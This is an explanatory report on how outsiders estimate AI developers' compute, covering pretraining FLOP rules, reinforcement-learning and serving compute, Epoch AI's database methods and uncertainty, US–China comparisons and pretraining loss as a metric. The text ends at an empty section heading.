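# How well outsiders can see reinforcement-learning and inference compute when they estimate AI leads

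## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving: what outsiders can see

Compute is the arithmetic that specialised chips perform to build and run AI models. It is one of the main inputs to AI, alongside data and research staff, and outsiders can count it more easily than most inputs because chipmakers report sales, data centres need large power connections, and some developers publish the size of their models and training data. Analysts therefore often compare compute to judge which company or country leads in AI. Their best figures cover the number of AI chips sold and pretraining, the first long phase of a model's training. But much of the work on those chips now goes to reinforcement learning, experiments and answering customers, and developers rarely publish how much compute these use.

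### From first experiment to customer

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer starts spending compute well before the model exists. This early compute goes to experiments at various scales, tests of individual ideas, synthetic data (text that models write to train other models), and whole models that the developer never releases, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

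In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. Predicting takes a forward pass through the model, and working out the adjustment takes a backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's method notes. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as just running the model on it.

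After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, and reinforcement learning (RL) is now a central part of that. *ReFlow* (2026), a paper on RL software, divides RL into two stages, generation and training. During generation, the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug, usually several times each, and each attempt is called a rollout. A program or a second model scores the rollouts, and in the training stage an algorithm updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next round. In agentic RL, a single rollout can run over many turns, as the model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that labs had concentrated on scaling up compute for this phase, and that major gains in capability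 were coming from it.

After a developer releases a model, every customer request requires more computation. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and serving compute is the part of inference compute used to answer customers. Training may continue after release. Epoch AI presumes, for example, that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on the already released GPT-4o family. A model's final training run is all the training that produced it, including the training of its base model, but not experiments or abandoned models. Research compute is broader and covers all of a developer's compute except serving.

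### Amounts and capacities

Analysts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. FLOP per second measures speed. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a theoretical peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on the more precise 16-bit numbers common in training. Real jobs run below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

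Anyone with those figures can estimate the compute used in a training run. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is within the range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4o.

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI explains in notes on its chip-ownership data that Google's seventh-generation TPU, an in-house AI chip, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. H100e measure computing capacity, like a power station's kilowatts, while FLOP measure the total computation performed, like the kilowatt-hours the station delivers.

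People easily confuse a company's computing capacity at one date with the computing it can do over a year, and in a fast-growing industry the error is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and about 1.74 million a year later. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged around 900,000 over 2025, so multiplying the year-end figure by twelve months would give nearly twice the computing OpenAI could have done.

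### The accounting identity

Everything a developer's chips do has to go somewhere, which gives an identity:

> chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = pretraining + reinforcement learning + experiments and synthetic data + serving + idle or internal use

Both sides are in FLOP. Internal use covers staff running models for their own work. An idle chip performs no FLOP, so the idle entry stands for what the chip would have done at the fleet's normal utilisation. (Some smaller items, such as fine-tuning on worked examples, also belong on the right.)

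Using a single utilisation figure for both pretraining and RL is a simplification. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, because generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than training does. Their appendix gives an even lower range for RL, 1–10%. At 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, a developer that split its chip time or cloud bill evenly between the two, using the same chips, would perform two and a half times as many FLOP in pretraining. Even this careful article gives two quite different ranges for RL, which suggests that people outside the labs know little about RL utilisation.

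Outsiders can estimate total AI compute reasonably well from chip sales or electricity capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these figures as most likely IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other overhead, and converts them into numbers of chips.

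Pretraining is the one part of a developer's compute that outsiders can often work out on their own. If the developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, they can estimate pretraining compute at about six FLOP per parameter per token. But developers do not always publish even that much about training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of which chips were used for at least 40% of top models.

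Outsiders have only fragmentary data on compute used for anything other than pretraining. Leaked figures for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending show $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and a further sum for research. Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combines the two at about $5 billion. Subtracting pretraining from the total does not help much, because the large remainder still combines RL, experiments, serving and idle time.

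The compute used in visible training runs can fall while a lab's total compute rises, so an outsider who follows only those runs can wrongly conclude that the lab is cutting back. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion.

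### Owning, renting and using chips

Chips can be counted by owner or by user, and the choice can reverse a ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so Google, with around five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, ranks far above OpenAI.

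However, Google's chips also serve its cloud customers, search and advertising, and Google DeepMind, the division that develops its leading models, uses only some of them. When Epoch AI counted chips by user rather than owner, its median estimate was 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI. Google does not publish how it divides its fleet, so DeepMind's plausible range is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and OpenAI's narrow lead may not be real. Still, the two developers are close, which the ownership figures do not show.

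Rental deals can also change a lead quickly, without any chips changing owner. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet was 1.19 million H100e and xAI's was 615,000. Applied to those fleets, the contract would have raised Anthropic's usable compute from 1.9 times xAI's to 4.7 times.

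Counting compute by who uses it is ambiguous when cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developer may be unable to redirect to research. Whether to count those chips as the developer's compute is a matter of convention, and Epoch AI estimates that the choice changes its figures by around 10–25%. For judging what a developer can do next, the chips it uses are a better measure than the chips it owns, and the chips whose work it can direct are a better measure than either.

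### Where reinforcement learning ends and serving begins

Two of the unseen terms, RL and serving, are hard to separate even in principle if all one has is the hardware. Generating a rollout and answering a customer are both inference: the model reads some text and writes more. And rollouts are a large part of RL. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, profiled agentic RL on two small open models with 16 chips, generating rollouts took over 70% of the total time. (That is a share of time, so it does not carry over directly to FLOP.)

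Many organisations keep separate clusters for RL and for customers, run by separate teams, so a chip's location is a decent clue to its purpose. But they can save money by combining the two, because providers size their serving clusters for peak traffic and the chips are underused the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight chips, which averaged 18.9% compute utilisation. The replay was small and did not measure a whole company's fleet, but the incentive to use spare capacity is general. Their system, ROSE, runs rollouts on the same chips that answer customers and gives customers priority when traffic surges. *ModelLess* (2026) instead reassigns whole groups of serving chips to rollouts and to batch jobs that can wait. It also describes a third system, RLBoost, that collects spare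 production capacity for rollouts.

A sales record or satellite photograph of such a data centre would look the same whichever job the chips were doing. Monitoring on the chips themselves could do somewhat better. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, though this may stop working as the two converge. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would count rollouts as inference, along with customer traffic.

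Compute used to generate model output has to be classified by how the output is used. It counts as RL if the developer scores the output and then uses it to update the model, as serving if a customer reads the output, and as synthetic data generation if the developer stores the output to train a later model. The developer's records show which of these happened, but outsiders seldom see them.

### What counts as a lead

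People state an AI lead either as a ratio of compute or as a time gap, meaning the months a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Dan Wang gives both for the United States in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). He writes that its leading labs are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the country has roughly seven times China's compute capacity.

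Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If a follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it needs ln(ratio) / ln(*g*) years to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would take about 21 months to reach the leader's present level from a sevenfold gap, well over twice the gap Wang reports between the models. Anyone who reports a lead in months should therefore specify whether it refers to compute or to models.

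Governments care about the ratio of US to Chinese compute mainly because of export controls. In January 2026 the US government issued rules that would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* objects that this could let China buy two million chips, and puts the current US advantage at 9 to 12 times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the US advantage in compute produced during 2026 alone at 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unrestricted H200 sales. The estimates differ partly because AI Frontiers covers the current balance and IFP covers only one year's production. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hardly stop any one training run but constrain a country's whole AI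 ecosystem much more, which is a reason to compare total compute.

Forecasters also need compute figures. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, measures the world's computing power in H100-equivalents. AI developers, who have a stake in the outcome, base arguments on compute too. Anthropic has published two scenarios for the US–China contest in 2028 that depend partly on whether Washington tightens Chinese labs' access to advanced chips.

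Outsiders can estimate total compute, but mostly not how it is split between pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving. If the unseen part were the same multiple of the visible part for everyone being compared, it would cancel out of any ratio. It may not be, so the unseen part could change estimates of who is ahead and by how much.

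## How public databases estimate training compute

The largest public collection of training-compute figures is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models, which its *AI scaling* page describes as covering 1950 to the present. Staff find models in papers, press releases and news reports, with help from an automated weekly search, and try to add major ones within two weeks of release. If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise someone has to estimate it by counting operations, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, or working backwards from the model's test scores.

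### Counting operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter and the backward pass another 4. Hence the rule of six:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

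If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, the parameter count in the rule has to be the number active on each token. For a hypothetical model that has 600 billion parameters, activates 40 billion per token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count by mistake would make the estimate fifteen times as high.

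The rule is only approximate, even for dense models. For the first transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models), Epoch AI also adds up the arithmetic layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, mainly because it counts about 62 million parameters, out of 213 million, that sit in tables for looking up words, which takes no arithmetic. Such tables are a much smaller share of a large model. On long documents, the rule underestimates compute because it leaves out the arithmetic of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

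### Multiplying chips by time

If the developer describes the hardware instead, the estimate is number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation. Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer wrote that one version, iGPT-L, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip), but did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

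Two of the inputs, utilisation and number format, are guesses. At 50% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. A wrong guess about number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 GPU but not the number format, and this omission alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

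Outsiders can check the two methods against each other for Llama 2, because Meta published the model's chip-hours as well as its parameter and token counts. Training the 70-billion-parameter version took 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 40% utilisation, this gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within 10% of the figure from counting operations. But few developers publish enough to run both calculations. Epoch AI has a utilisation figure for 63 of the 3,731 models in its documentation, and a chip count for 860.

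Neither method adjusts for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore get up to twice the FLOP from the same H100s in the same time, which would make the run look bigger.

### Working backwards from test scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the undisclosed model's score on each curve and reads off the corresponding compute. To check the fit, it holds back some of the known results and sees whether the curves still give reasonable values. It can also combine the estimate with other evidence about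 the developer's resources.

When benchmark scores rise with compute along an S-shaped curve, scores near the middle give much more precise estimates of compute than scores near the top. Suppose that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by seven. A one-point error in the score then changes the inferred compute by about 5% for a model that scores around 50%, but by more than 60% between 97% and 98%. A benchmark is therefore of little use for estimating compute once models get close to full marks.

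A worse problem is that the method assumes the undisclosed model turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models on the curve. To measure how much this efficiency can change, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public training data and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute in the largest training runs, so the exact multiples may not hold at the frontier. Still, someone who placed a model with 2025 data on a curve from 2019 could overestimate its compute by a factor of about ten. Epoch AI limits this error by using comparison models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for leading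 models from 2024, it used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

That helps with differences between years, but it can't remove differences between developers in the same year. If two labs spend equal compute but one has better data or better reinforcement learning, that lab's model scores higher, and its compute estimated from the curve might be three times the other's. An analyst who cites this threefold difference as evidence that the lab is ahead is only restating the test scores. Epoch AI advises excluding these estimates from analyses of how benchmarks relate to compute, and it provides a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Anyone who uses compute to support or explain a capability lead should also exclude them.

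The estimates show roughly how much compute a typical lab would have needed to get a model's scores. That may be enough to judge whether the model probably passed a regulatory threshold such as the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How wrong the figures can be

Each record has a confidence label, which Epoch AI has defined as a 90% interval since June 2024. Most users want to compare two models, and the ratio of two estimates is less certain than either estimate. The third column below shows the uncertainty of the ratio, assuming the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale.

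| Label | One model, 90% range | Ratio of two such models, 90% range | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | within about 5 times | The developer reports compute, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | within 10 times | within about 26 times | An important detail is missing, such as number format |
| Speculative | within 31 times | within about 130 times | Leaks, test scores, or plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

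When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI either labels its compute estimate for the model Speculative or gives no estimate. It cites GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration.

If the database lists one Speculative model with three times the compute of another, and nothing else is known, the chance that the first really used more is only about 65%. For two Confident entries with the same gap, it is about 88%. The true chances are slightly higher, because some errors, such as a utilisation guess that is too high for every model, affect both estimates and cancel in the ratio. But people interested in AI leads mostly want to compare closed models from a handful of companies, and the ranges are widest for developers that disclose least.

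### Where reinforcement learning goes, and what is missing

Epoch AI defines its training compute field as the total for a model, "pretrain + finetune". Its estimation guide also describes a total that includes any pretrained base model, but puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It isn't clear whether that column repeats part of the total or adds to it. Neither definition mentions RL. Only the definition of the training time field does, and that field covers every phase of training.

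DataHub's March 2026 copy of the database's structure lists more columns, including one for post-training compute and, for frontier models, one for compute used to generate synthetic data. The database therefore has columns where RL compute could be recorded, but developers would have to publish information to fill them.

In practice, the estimation method probably matters more than the definition. Multiplying parameters by pretraining tokens leaves out RL, even if the training-compute field is supposed to include it. Counting gradient updates, which Epoch AI also accepts, would leave out the rollouts, because the model generates them with forward passes alone. Chip-hours can capture RL if the developer's hours cover it. But RL tends to run at lower utilisation than pretraining, so applying the pretraining utilisation rate to all the hours would overestimate the FLOP.

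Only 260 entries in the database have a figure for fine-tuning compute, although 709 name a base model. A blank means the amount is unknown, so treating it as zero would understate the compute used for the models with the most post-training.

The main compute field has a figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. The database spans seven decades and includes many small and academic models, so this overall rate is a poor guide to coverage of the newest and largest ones. The documentation gives no separate rate for recent frontier models. That rate can't be calculated from the "frontier" label, which 138 models carry, because the label marks models that ranked near the top by training compute when they came out (the top 5 in the field definitions, the top 10 in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025)), and a model without an estimate has no rank.

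The closest available figure for coverage comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which found compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. "Notable" means state of the art, widely used, highly cited, expensive or historically significant, so the group is broader than the frontier. Coverage had been improving since 2010, with the number of notable models that have a compute value growing by 18% a year and the total number by 12%. The information needed to estimate compute is scarcer for closed models, and Hugging Face noted in June 2026 that Epoch's database lists training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models.

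The same 2025 projections count DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. This keeps the count manageable, but Epoch AI acknowledges that some post-trained versions could be significant in their own right. R1 is a good example because it differs from V3 in its post-training, the part of training that the database captures least well.

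### Adding up the entries by country

Because each entry names the developer's country, training compute can be added up by country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the share of estimated training compute for Epoch AI's notable models that comes from the United States, China and everyone else each year. If a model has developers in several countries, its compute is split equally among them. The United States and China now account for nearly all of the total. Poleg warns that the chart covers a selected set of models and is "not a census of national AI investment".

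The warning matters because a few giant runs dominate any sum of this kind, so one bad estimate can change the result. Suppose American models add up to 9 units of compute and Chinese models to 1, and 6 of the American units come from a single Speculative entry. The American share is then 90%. If that model really used a tenth of the recorded compute, the share would be 78%, and if it used ten times as much, the share would be 98%. Both errors are well within the 31-fold band for Speculative entries.

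The chart also leaves out models without a compute figure, and these gaps are probably not random, because whether a model has a figure depends on how much its developer publishes. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, which are one of the two inputs to the six-FLOP rule. A country whose labs mostly release weights will therefore have more of its training counted, and with smaller errors, than a country whose labs keep their models closed.

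Double counting is possible too. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute to include the compute used to train any pretrained model it builds on. If a Chinese lab fine-tunes an American base model and both are in the database, the original run could count once for each country. Poleg's method counts each multinational model only once but has no step for shared base models.

Even a perfect version of the chart would cover only the final training runs of released models, and it would count each run toward the developer's home country even if the chips were elsewhere. Chip counts are a better starting point for estimating national compute totals.

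### What a loss record adds

Outsiders got a different kind of evidence in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed using it to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety limits, and acknowledged that the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

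*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in the test text, the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct token.

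METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit uses only about a dozen models, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

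It would be natural to conclude that OpenAI's training runs suddenly got much bigger. They may have, but loss alone can't show it. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes, loss falls predictably as a power law when a developer scales up model size, data and compute. In principle, one could run that relationship in reverse and infer compute from loss. The answer depends heavily on numbers that outsiders don't have. If loss falls with the 0.1 power of compute and can go all the way to zero, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.05 it takes about 37 times. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, below which no model can go, it takes about 95 times. (These exponents and the floor are illustrations, not measurements of OpenAI's models.)

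All three calculations also assume that the training recipe stays the same, but it changes. Better data and algorithms lower the loss without extra FLOP. A larger share of code in the training data might also lower it, because OpenAI tests on code. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from scale.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the break has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used compute that had been available for some time. This explanation fits the timing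 well, and the steep slope would then partly reflect catching up. The split between extra compute and better methods remains unknown.

Loss reflects the combined effect of compute, data and method in pretraining, whereas FLOP counts only the compute. Loss is better evidence of how good a developer's base models are, and it is measured directly instead of relying on a guess about hardware. OpenAI's record also includes an unreleased model, which a database of publicly known models would miss.

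Comparing loss between companies is harder. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, but comparing it with OpenAI's does not show who is ahead, because loss is an average per token and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a loss of 0.80, the second has a loss of 1.00. The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. It also notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape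 of the curve is a measurement artefact.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. They worry more that companies would game the test. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, and subtler tricks could also make a strong model look weak. If limits were based on perplexity, outsiders would need auditors with access to the training code and data.

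Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on RL at all, so it misses RL just as most of the FLOP estimates do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. An outsider with the complete loss record and an exact pretraining FLOP count for every model would have missed most of that progress.

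## Reinforcement-learning compute and why it goes unrecorded

The formula for reinforcement-learning compute is almost as simple as the six-FLOP rule for pretraining, but it needs at least five inputs, and developers rarely publish them all. The pretraining rule needs only two, the model's active parameters and its training tokens, and some developers publish both.

### Counting one step

Take a model with N active parameters that generates T tokens of rollouts. Generation is a forward pass, so it costs about 2NT FLOP. The developer then updates the model on some fraction f of those tokens, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

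> RL compute ≈ 2NT + 6NfT = NT × (2 + 6f)

Suppose a model has 40 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In one RL step, it attempts 1,000 tasks 16 times each, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 160 million tokens. Generating them takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the developer trains on half of those tokens, the update takes another 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. After 5,000 steps, RL has used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.4% of the pretraining compute.

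Pretraining and RL use the same model, so N cancels out of the ratio and their token counts can be compared directly. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly expresses an RL budget as the number of ordinary training tokens that would take the same compute. If the developer trains on every rollout, RL matches pretraining compute once it has generated three quarters as many tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger V4 model, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. RL on that model would need about 25 trillion tokens of rollouts to match it.

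The formula leaves out several kinds of work. Scoring rollouts can take almost no compute or a great deal. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers two small open models, simple checks took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. If a second model of the same size reads every rollout instead, it adds another 2NT, which would raise the total in the example above by 40%. Epoch AI points out that regulators' compute metrics also omit the work of building such scoring models. The Cantonese project spent a further 16% and 28% of the computing time in its first RL stage calculating the probability of each token in the rollouts, which the update needs. Coding agents also have to set up and run software for each task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this work separately, and a FLOP count omits it.

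Long agentic rollouts raise a different problem, which is how many times to count each token. An agent that takes 50 turns and ends with 100,000 tokens of context would process about 2.5 million tokens if it reread everything at each turn, roughly 25 times the final length. In practice, developers store the intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first in-house reasoning model, says that its system could reuse 97–98% of its input this way. With reuse that high, counting each token once is about right, except that it leaves out the extra arithmetic of relating tokens to one another in a long context.

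Discarded attempts matter too, and Microsoft AI describes its filters in unusual detail. The model first attempts each problem 16 times. If it solves fewer than 5% or more than 80% of those attempts, the system drops the problem, and otherwise it generates 128 more. A second filter drops problems with a pass rate outside 10–80%, because attempts that nearly all succeed or nearly all fail teach the model little. Suppose 40 problems out of 100 pass the first filter and 32 of those pass the second. The model has then generated 6,720 attempts and learns from 4,096, or 61%. If only 10 pass the first filter and 8 the second, it learns from 36%. (The system also throws away rollouts from versions of the model that have become too old.)

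### The missing inputs

An outsider therefore needs the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the average length of an attempt, the share kept (f), and the size and use of any scoring model, as well as N. The share kept can change the total by at most a factor of four, since 2 + 6f runs from 2 to 8. The number of attempts can change it far more. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that developers use anywhere from a few attempts per question to hundreds.

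Average rollout length is probably the easiest input to get wrong, because developers tend to publish the limit instead. Microsoft AI started with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout and doubled it in stages to 128,000. It caps a training batch at 12,000 rollouts and describes runs of thousands of steps. Suppose one run took 5,000 steps with full batches and discarded nothing. It would have used 8 × 10²² FLOP if rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, and 8 × 10²³ if they averaged 50,000. Microsoft AI's model has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.6 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training (a later phase on more specialised data), which took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run could therefore be 1.2% or 12% of that, depending only on the average rollout length, which is hard to estimate from the 128,000-token limit.

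Papers surely omit these figures partly because of commercial secrecy, but I doubt that is the only reason, since even fairly open reports can leave the total hard to reconstruct.

A developer chooses the number of pretraining tokens in advance, but the number of rollout tokens depends on how long the model's attempts turn out to be and how many problems the filters drop. Developers can run the training without adding up the rollout tokens. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes a fixed number of attempts per prompt and no repeated prompts. To estimate the total number of rollout tokens, an outsider would still need the number of prompts and the length of the attempts.

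It can also be unclear which runs belong to a model. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL, one for science and competitive programming, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their outputs and finished with what it calls a lightweight round of RL. Anyone who counted only that last round would miss most of the RL behind the released model. Some of the RL also took place on base models that the company later replaced, and it carried the progress over by training each new base model on the old one's rollouts.

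Outsiders can't reliably work out the missing compute figures from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's method for doing this is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

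Better reporting would require little extra work. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and running the scoring model, and suggests that papers report the total FLOP and how it splits among the three.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

Even an exact FLOP count would understate how much of a developer's hardware time RL takes, because RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives utilisation ranges of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 23% and 10%, RL that uses 10% as many FLOP as pretraining takes about 23% as many chip-hours. The article's appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, and using its midpoint of about 3% raises the chip-hour figure to 72%.

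Microsoft AI's hardware figures allow a rough check. Its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 updated the model. If the model learned from every token, the 768 chips did three quarters of the arithmetic. If those chips ran at 20% utilisation, about what Microsoft AI achieved in pretraining, utilisation across the whole job would be about 4%, or about 6% if the model learned from only 36% of the tokens. Both figures are within the appendix's range and near the bottom of the range in the main text. If the updating chips were sometimes idle while waiting for rollouts, the true figure is lower.

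The Cantonese models show the same imbalance on a small scale. In their main RL stage, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP when a model learns from every rollout, so the chips must have done at least 13 times as many FLOP per second during the rest of the step. Much of the delay came from unusually long rollouts. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. In an earlier RL stage that used much less compute, generation took only 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. So no single utilisation figure for RL fits every run, even within one project.

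Chip-hours also show how large Microsoft AI's RL could have been. At 20% utilisation, its pretraining and mid-training would take about 3.9 million chip-hours, or 20 days on 8,192 chips. The largest RL job would use as many chip-hours in 34 days, but at 4–6% utilisation it would perform only 20–30% as many FLOP.

### What developers have disclosed

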